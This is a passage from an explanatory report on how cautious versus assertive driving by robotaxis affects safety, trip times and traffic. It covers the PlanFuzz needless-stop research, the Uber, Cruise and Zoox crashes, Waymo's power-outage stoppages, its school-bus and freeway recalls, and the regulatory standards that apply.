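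The 40 per cent reduction is based on only 13 crashes. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 65 per cent fewer crashes to 3 per cent more, so there may be no real difference. The roads were also only loosely matched, since 48 per cent of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of human drivers' crashes.

Waymo publishes figures for a much longer distance, 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes that injured someone, including those in which the Waymo car hit the vehicle ahead. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 169 over the same distance on similar streets. Rear-end crashes made up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the estimated human total, mainly because Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, 96 per cent fewer than the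 expected 404. An earlier study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, found the same reduction at intersections over 56.7 million miles.

Waymo's estimate of 169 includes an allowance for injury crashes that people never report. Without it, the expected number would be about 115, and Waymo's 88 would be 23 per cent below that number instead of 48 per cent below the estimate. The allowance is reasonable, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on it.

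These comparisons are decent evidence that Waymo's driving overall does not make rear-end crashes more common, but they can't rule out that caution causes some of them. A car might prevent several crashes by slowing gently at traffic lights, cause one by braking hard for a driver who was never going to pull out, and still have a lower rear-end crash rate than a human driver.

### Looking for needless braking in crash reports

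Jang looked for signs of this in federal reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved at least a minor injury, an airbag or a tow. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times for every time they hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers, the ratio is one to one. Jang points out that abrupt braking could explain part of that difference, because it could get driverless cars hit more often. But the driverless cars were stationary at impact in 52 per cent of rear-end crashes, compared with 65 per cent for human-driven cars, and Jang sees no sign of the problem in those figures.

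This is a weak test. When a car brakes without warning, a driver following too closely may hit it before it has stopped. Needless braking could therefore lower the stationary share, which is the direction of the difference Jang found. A better test would use the cars' recordings to check how hard they braked before each crash and whether an attentive person would have braked too.

The written accounts in the reports are unlikely to settle the matter, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model read them and decide which vehicle struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car struck the other vehicle. The model identified only seven of these, so Jang used the points of contact to calculate the rear-end ratio.

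Jang's data are more encouraging about turns like the one in the left-turn example. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Waymo's total crash rate is also lower, which implies that its cars have these crashes at a much lower rate than human drivers do. Caution at such turns may be one reason. But nobody counted how many of these turns the cars made, and a fleet whose routes avoided them would also have few such crashes.

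A matched study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), which Jang discusses, seems to conflict with this. It found that accidents while turning were about twice as likely for automated vehicles as for human-driven ones. But the study included cars that only assist a human driver, so it is weaker evidence about driverless cars.

### Stopping for a cardboard box

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched directly for needless stops. They worried that somebody could strand a self-driving car by leaving ordinary objects near the road.

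They first had to define a needless stop. For eight driving situations, including following a lane and crossing an intersection, they wrote down conditions under which the car ought to carry on. For example, a car following its lane should not stop for stationary objects that are completely outside it. Their testing program, PlanFuzz, then searched for violations:

1. It placed objects around the car at random, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians and other vehicles.
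2. If an object broke the conditions, it moved that object to a nearby place that met them, such as just outside the lane.
3. It ran the planner and measured how close the code came to giving up the manoeuvre.
4. It kept the arrangements that came closest, varied them and tried again.

The planner received the exact position and size of every object, so poor sensing could not explain a stop.

PlanFuzz found seven flaws in two versions of Apollo, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and two in one version of Autoware. Eight of the nine flaws could keep the car from reaching its destination, usually by making it stop permanently. The other caused an emergency stop.

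One of Apollo's flaws came from keeping 0.4 metres clear of any stationary object, even one outside the lane. If there was a box just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, Apollo subtracted 0.8 metres, which left 1.9 metres of usable road. It assumed the car was 2.11 metres wide, so it treated the empty lane as blocked.

The Autoware driving software required 1.2 metres of clearance, so it could treat lanes up to 4.35 metres wide as blocked. In a simulation, the car stopped about 10 metres short of two boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car past a box and a bin in a car park and ran Autoware on the sensor recordings. The software decided to stop in every frame.

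Uncertainty about human drivers played a fairly small part in these flaws. The researchers blame three on safety margins that were too large, one probably on a programming error, and five on overcautious judgements of what others intended. Two of those five concerned vehicles, two pedestrians and one parked bicycles. At a four-way stop, Apollo treated any bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane as waiting for its turn, so two parked bicycles could hold the car at an empty intersection forever.

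One of the vehicle flaws is closer to the problem of predicting drivers. When changing lanes, Apollo treated any vehicle within 2.5 metres of the centre of the target lane as occupying that lane. A car following closely in Apollo's own lane could be within that distance, so Apollo gave up the lane change even though the target lane was empty. A better forecast of the following driver's behaviour would help only if the planner used it instead of the fixed distance.

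Wan and colleagues warn that simply shrinking the margins could make the cars less safe. They suggest adjusting the margins to the situation, for instance by allowing smaller ones at low speed, when a car needs less room.

PlanFuzz searched for failures, so the nine flaws it found are weak evidence of how often a car would stop on an ordinary trip. The researchers did not test Waymo's software, but they describe a passenger's video of a Waymo car that got stuck near traffic cones that were not blocking its way, which delayed the trip by more than ten minutes. Remote staff made the problem worse, and a roadside crew had to come. The screen inside the car showed the surroundings correctly, so the researchers suspect the planner was at fault, but they can't be certain.

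### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a power outage hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and intersections, and the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, asked the company to explain. Waymo (2026) filed its answer on 30 January.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go, and waits for the reply. According to the filing, this caused no notable problems for the first few hours:

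| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic lights fail |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and replies slow down |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

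Asking remote workers for help delays a car little when few cars ask at once, but a long queue can form even if every car follows a sensible rule for when to ask. If workers can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive each minute, 100 cars will be waiting after 20 minutes, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They recorded 1,593 "stoppage events", which the regulator defines as stops of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. That is nearly two per car and at least 53 hours stopped in total. The commission also asked how long the stops lasted, but the filing gives no durations beyond the two-minute minimum.

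The car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of the stops. In the rest, at most 63, people had to retrieve the car manually, including some where it had parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car.

Waymo says that dark traffic lights did not cause all 1,593 stops. The total may include cars held up by congestion, other people's erratic driving, or routine conditions such as a crowded merge or a stationary vehicle ahead. Waymo adds that it isn't always possible to tell afterwards whether a car needed the help it received. These explanations are plausible, and a human driver would have been stuck in some of the same places. But Waymo has an interest in making the number look less serious, and it doesn't say how many stops had each cause.

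Waymo describes a backlog of requests as the main cause. Uncertainty about human drivers played a smaller, unmeasured part. At a dark intersection, a car has to predict whether other drivers will take turns, which may be one reason it asks for confirmation. The filing doesn't separate this from uncertainty about the traffic light itself.

To reduce the backlog, Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can mark a whole area as blacked out. Cars there then have more evidence that the lights have failed, so they need to send fewer requests. This can save time without making them accept riskier gaps in traffic.

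### Why robotaxi trips took longer

Landymore reports in *Study Finds Self-Driving Waymos Are More Expensive Than Taxis* that Forbes compared Waymo with Uber and Lyft on 50 rides in Los Angeles. The comparison used the times the apps estimated at booking rather than measured times. The average estimated trip was 33 minutes 58 seconds with Waymo and 15 minutes 20 seconds with a human driver. The average estimated wait for pick-up was 7.2 minutes with Waymo and 3.4 minutes with a human driver.

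Waymo's cars did not use freeways at the time, which could account for most of the difference. On a hypothetical ten-mile trip, a human driver who averages 50 miles per hour for seven miles of freeway and 20 for three miles of city streets arrives in about 17 minutes. A car that drives all ten miles on city streets at 20 miles per hour takes 30 minutes, even if it never hesitates. Waymo began using some freeways in November 2025, so the Forbes figures don't reliably reflect its trips since then.

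Waymo's cars also kept to the speed limit. On five miles of clear road, driving at 35 miles per hour instead of 40 adds about one minute. That delay comes from a form of caution, but a perfect forecast of what other drivers will do would not remove it.

Hesitation at junctions probably explains much less of the delay. In the earlier calculation for busy, randomly arriving traffic, waiting for an eight-second gap instead of a four-second one added 28 seconds to a turn. A car would need about 40 such turns in one trip to lose the 18 and a half minutes in the Forbes test. Hesitation could still matter on a short trip with one or two difficult turns.

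The longer wait for pick-up depends mostly on how many cars a company has and where they are. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) describes Obi's comparison of nearly 95,000 Waymo, Tesla, Uber and Lyft rides in San Francisco and the South Bay. Tesla had about 156 cars there and Waymo had roughly 1,000, a large enough difference to make Tesla's customers wait longer regardless of how its cars drive. Obi's sample is far larger than Forbes', but it covers prices and waiting times, so it can't show whether cautious driving made the trips slower.

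To measure that, researchers would have to send a robotaxi and a human driver along the same route at the same time and record each delay. They could then count the usable gaps in traffic that each one did not take.

### Delay for everyone else

There is little direct evidence of how much cautious cars slow other traffic. Waymo makes the clearest admission, stating in its filing that its stationary cars added to congestion during the outage. It doesn't estimate how much they added, and the streets were already in disorder. In Tech Briefs' *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Wan warns that overly conservative software can lead to a car "becoming a traffic obstruction, or worse", but the Irvine experiments did not measure delays to other drivers.

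Most of this delay would not show up in robotaxi trip times because it affects other drivers. If a robotaxi waits an extra 28 seconds to turn left and three cars are stuck behind it, those drivers lose 84 seconds between them and the passenger loses 28. A robotaxi that stops in the only lane of a busy street can delay many more people.

Robotaxis can also slow traffic by adding cars to the road. Nearly half of the driverless Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. That share is only a rough guide to how much the cars drive empty, but empty cars take up road space even when they aren't driving too cautiously. A before-and-after study of congestion in a city with robotaxis would therefore have to separate the effect of the added cars from that of their caution.

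## What happened when cars drove less cautiously

The less time a self-driving car spends waiting, the more it depends on its forecasts of what people will do. Those forecasts failed in three crashes. In 2018, Uber's software did not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road. In 2022 and 2025, a Cruise car and a Zoox car each predicted danger from another driver and tried to avoid it, but the driver did not do what the car had predicted. Waymo deliberately made its cars more assertive after years of cautious driving, and the effect on safety is still unclear.

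### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's recordings to work out what its software had predicted she would do.

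| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
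| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane, directly in its way |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only after tracking that person as a pedestrian for a while, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

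The software planned to steer around her with 1.5 seconds left. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and the situation counted as an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the investigators that it added this delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. The employee was supposed to step in, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact.

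When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software could no longer avoid the collision. Uber had not designed it to brake fully just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The delay traded safety for a smoother ride, but removing it alone would not have prevented this crash. When the delay began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and travelling at 43 miles per hour. If the car had started braking then, within Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, it would still have hit her at about 30 miles per hour. With the higher limit that Uber adopted afterwards, it would have hit her at about 22 miles per hour. These rough estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. A better forecast would have helped far more, because the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact.

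After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake fully even if that could only make a collision less severe, and allowed braking to build up four times as fast. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians who might intend to cross away from a crosswalk. When Uber simulated the crash with the newer software, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Uber also left Volvo's own emergency braking switched on and went back to having two employees in each test car.

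Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay. That suggests the delay had prevented few of them, but by then Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles per hour. A car has more time to check a hazard at that speed, so the result may not apply at 45 miles per hour.

### Cruise's left turn

Cruise's crash was much closer to the left-turn example. On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise car was turning left across oncoming traffic without a green arrow. An oncoming car was going about 40 miles per hour, where the limit was 25, in a lane reserved for buses and right-turning vehicles.

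The Cruise car was making a turn and predicted that the other driver would turn right into the same road, so it braked hard mid-turn to avoid a head-on collision. The other driver instead left the turning lane, went straight and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. This account comes from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which Cruise itself wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

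The forecast was reasonable, since most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, and the police found the other driver most at fault. The Cruise car predicted a severe collision and took emergency action, so it didn't crash because it underestimated the danger. However, stopping was safe only if the other driver turned, and that driver was going 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, which suggested they might break other rules too. Giving safety more weight in the planner's objective would not have fixed this, because the planner was already acting to avoid the more serious crash.

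Cruise stopped its cars from making such turns and reduced the area where they drove. On 6 July, it released software with better predictions, then gradually reintroduced the turns. Cruise concluded that the new software would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash. The recall covered the driving systems of 80 vehicles.

According to Cruise, this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. The true rate can't be estimated precisely from a single event, and could be anywhere from about 1 in 22,000 to 1 in 5 million. Even the low end of that range is above the illustrative break-even crash risk of 1 in 18 million calculated earlier.

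### Zoox and the driver who stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas approached a car that was edging out of a driveway. The Zoox software predicted with high confidence that the car would pull out into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi slowed down and steered right, but the other driver stopped to let it pass, and the two vehicles collided (Claims Journal, 2025). Nobody was hurt.

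The robotaxi was presumably steering for the space that the other car would leave as it moved forward, which would have worked if the driver had kept going. But the driver was edging forward, so they may have been waiting to see what the robotaxi would do. To stay safe whether the driver went or stopped, the robotaxi would have had to slow down earlier and lose some time.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox calls the forecast "inaccurately confident". A less confident forecast could have led the planner to allow for both possibilities. Zoox also found that the problem occurred only above 40 miles per hour. That is plausible, because the robotaxi would have had more time to correct the error at lower speeds. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 miles per hour, compared with 16 metres from 25 miles per hour.

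Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Two days later, it restarted them in areas where they would stay below 40 miles per hour, while its engineers worked on the software. By 17 April, it had updated every car on public roads, and it later recalled the old software on 270 vehicles. The temporary speed restriction is a good example of limited caution, because it added delay only where Zoox had found the danger.

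### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

Waymo deliberately and gradually made its cars less cautious. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (June 2025) reported that the company had confirmed it was testing more assertive behaviour. For example, its cars would start rolling at a crosswalk when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing, as many human drivers do.

The change got much more attention that December. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, Bindley (2025) quotes Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said this was necessary to run more cars in San Francisco, because the city gets so busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

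Bindley told NPR in WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo's older cars would reliably let another driver go first when both arrived at a four-way stop together. A Waymo that arrives first is now more likely to take its turn. This saves time without breaking any rule, and it may also make the car easier to predict. Human drivers left smaller gaps when cutting in, which might suggest they had learned that Waymo's cars always gave way. If so, a more assertive car could also discourage them from taking advantage of it.

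Ludwick gives an example of two traffic rules that conflict. Drivers should not cross a double yellow line, but they also should not obstruct traffic, so a person stuck behind a stopped delivery truck will usually go round it. Waymo's cars now do the same, as Google's already did by 2015.

People who met the cars in San Francisco had mixed opinions:

- Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo's cars, used to avoid taking them downtown because they weren't agile enough. She now finds that they manoeuvre at least as well as an Uber driver, although they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars.
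- Marc Schreiber was walking over a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front. It took him by surprise, and he preferred the cars when they followed the law strictly.
- Sophia Yen saw two of the cars change lanes at the same time in a two-lane tunnel, and compared them to an aggressive New York taxi driver.

Bindley also describes a Waymo that changed lanes without signalling, and relays a second-hand report of one that slowed at an intersection without stopping. Waymo says its cars are designed to come to a full stop and respect the rules of the road. Ludwick declined to discuss particular cases.

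In September 2025, two police officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo make a U-turn beside a sign forbidding it. They pulled the car over, and a Waymo employee apologised through its speaker. The officers could not issue a ticket because California law at the time did not let police cite a car without a driver. A cautious car would have made the same U-turn if it had failed to detect the sign or had the wrong rule in its map, so the incident is not clear evidence of less cautious driving.

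These accounts are good evidence that the cars' behaviour changed, since riders, pedestrians and the company all agree that it did. They are much weaker evidence about how often the cars break rules, because people tend to remember and report the strange cases. They also don't measure how much time the change saves. A rolling start at a crosswalk might save a second, while going round a double-parked van could save several minutes. It would have for Jeffries, who once got stuck behind one while somebody unloaded furniture.

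### School buses

Traffic in the United States generally has to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for these buses, then drove on before the lights stopped flashing or the sign folded away.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software could wrongly determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move.

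The violations began with software dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The feature had not caused this problem with the old predictions but led to dangerous behaviour with the new ones, so testing the feature and the new prediction method separately would not necessarily have found the fault.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a bus and then kept going. It linked 12 police citations to the fault and reported no collisions. It updated the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and in December it recalled the old software on 3,067 vehicles. The updated software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

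The violations continued, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was good enough. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the new software. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica.

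No investigator has shown a connection between assertive driving and either the school-bus violations or the crash in Santa Monica. For the buses, the timing fits, and the feature behind the original fault had much the same purpose that Ludwick gave for the new style, which was to avoid holding up traffic. But Waymo attributes the fault to a feature that was older than the August software and to a change in prediction, and its recall report doesn't mention assertive driving.

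### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's self-driving cars from the state's freeways after two incidents in the San Francisco Bay Area. In one, three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101. In the other, a car appeared to try to get past highway patrol officers holding back traffic on Highway 280. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*).

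Waymo had already tried to fix this problem once. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area. Each time, Waymo restricted its freeway driving. In June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, and its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

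In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says that in the May incidents its cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second error is closer to excessive caution than to impatience, because a car can enter a dangerous place while trying to avoid another hazard. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car down when it might be in one.

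After the November ban, Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company then filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced this recall, and said these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

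The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's signals before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its software for this on 6 November. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet.

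The freeway ban and the recalls that followed it concerned construction zones and police control of traffic. Nobody has shown that Waymo's more assertive style caused any of these incidents. The attempt to pass the highway patrol may have come from assertive driving or from a failure to identify why the officers were driving slowly.

The freeway ban also added about 13 minutes to the ten-mile trip in the earlier example, far more than a car could save at a few junctions. A passenger on a trip like that would benefit far more from a car that reliably recognises closed lanes than from one that turns left more boldly.

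### Whether crash rates changed

Waymo's figures cover 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, so they include the more assertive cars. *Waymo Spotlights Safety Record* describes one of the company's comparisons with human drivers, which looked at crashes that led to a police report, an injury or an inflated airbag because Waymo considers these more relevant than minor collisions. Such a comparison can miss a rise in minor crashes.

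The best independent check is by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, who found that Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent below that of human drivers. But their data and Jang's crash data both end in 2024, before Waymo confirmed the change in driving style, so the independent evidence is mostly about the older, more deferential cars.

Waymo's figures allow a rough check of its later driving. Its earlier study of intersection crashes covered 56.7 million miles, up to January 2025, so the cars must have driven the other 214 million miles after that. Over the whole period, they had 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Even if all 15 happened in the later miles, that would be about 95 per cent fewer than the 320 or so that human drivers would have had over that distance, if their expected rate stayed the same.

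This is decent evidence that the assertive cars remain far safer than human drivers at intersections, at least by Waymo's method of comparison. It can't show whether they are as safe as the cautious cars were. At a rate of 15 crashes in 271 million miles, a fleet would have about three in 50 million miles. If assertive driving doubled the rate, it would have five or six, but a fleet whose rate had not changed would also have five or more by chance about one time in seven.

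A simple comparison of crash rates before and after the change would have other problems. The new style arrived gradually through software updates, so there is no clear date to divide the data. Over the same period, Waymo expanded its fleet, began carrying passengers on freeways and changed how its cars predict what other drivers will do. Any of these could have changed the crash rate.

Raw crash counts are even less useful. Companies reported 927 crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA in 12 months, according to a paper from the California State Assembly. That number includes every company, and it would rise as fleets grew even if each car became safer.

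A better test would randomly assign cars in the same city to run either the assertive software or the older software. Researchers could then compare how often each group braked hard, passed close to somebody or made another driver brake. These events are much more common than injuries, so a difference would show up sooner. Researchers could also measure how much time the assertive cars saved, which the published crash figures don't measure.

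Crash rates would also have missed most of the failures that led to recalls. The 12 school-bus citations and the 16 cars that entered freeway construction zones in April, May and November 2026 involved no reported collisions. Waymo could cite its low crash rate throughout. Regulators were still right to act, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus could hit a child who steps out.

### The risks that human drivers choose to take

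In *What humanlike errors do autonomous vehicles need to avoid to maximize safety?*, Mueller, Cicchino and Zuby (2020), also of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined more than 5,000 crashes in the United States that were serious enough for the police to report.

In 24 per cent of the crashes, the only driver errors were failures to see or recognise a hazard. In another 10 per cent, a driver was incapacitated, for example by alcohol or sleep. A self-driving car could avoid these crashes just by sensing well and staying alert. Most of the remaining two-thirds involved other errors, such as driving too fast for the conditions, making an illegal manoeuvre or misjudging what someone else would do. A self-driving car would avoid those only if its engineers designed it not to take the same risks.

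The 68 per cent reduction that Teoh and colleagues found is twice what the 2020 study estimated for better sensing and constant alertness alone. That suggests a large part of Waymo's advantage came from safer decisions, which could be lost if the cars drove more like humans. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 2020 study assumed that every car drove itself and used a different set of crashes.

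The 2020 study's argument is also much stronger against some kinds of human-like driving than others. Speeding and failing to stop increase the danger directly. Taking one's turn at a four-way stop does not obviously do so, and it may prevent confusion. The study sorts crashes by the errors drivers made, so it cannot show how many happened because somebody was too hesitant. It is evidence against copying a human driver's speed, but not against making a car decisive.

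### What regulators require

California has tightened its rules since the officers in San Bruno had to let the Waymo go. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that police can now cite driverless cars for traffic violations. Emergency officials can also electronically order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the cars must leave or avoid it within two minutes. That could help in an emergency like the 2025 San Francisco power outage.

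Companies must also meet stricter safety criteria to get a permit, follow new standards for remote staff and report more data, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The DMV can restrict or suspend a company's permit if it ignores an emergency order.

Traffic citations work well against clear violations, such as an illegal U-turn, but are less useful for judging how cautiously a car drives. A car can take a gap that is too short without breaking a rule an officer could cite.

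Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard, requiring ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is harder to meet than the usual comparison with the average for all drivers, because that average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone.

Suppose careless drivers drive a tenth of all miles and have half of all crashes. Careful drivers then have the other half over nine-tenths of the miles, so their crash rate is about 44 per cent below the average. A self-driving car with 30 per cent fewer crashes than the average driver would fail the British test, while one with 68 per cent fewer would pass.

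The word "competent" also matters for time efficiency, because a competent driver takes a safe gap when they see one. The standard therefore does not require a car to wait for the longest gap it can find. But it does not set a minimum gap, and regulators would still have to decide what a careful driver does when an oncoming car is 45 metres away and might turn.
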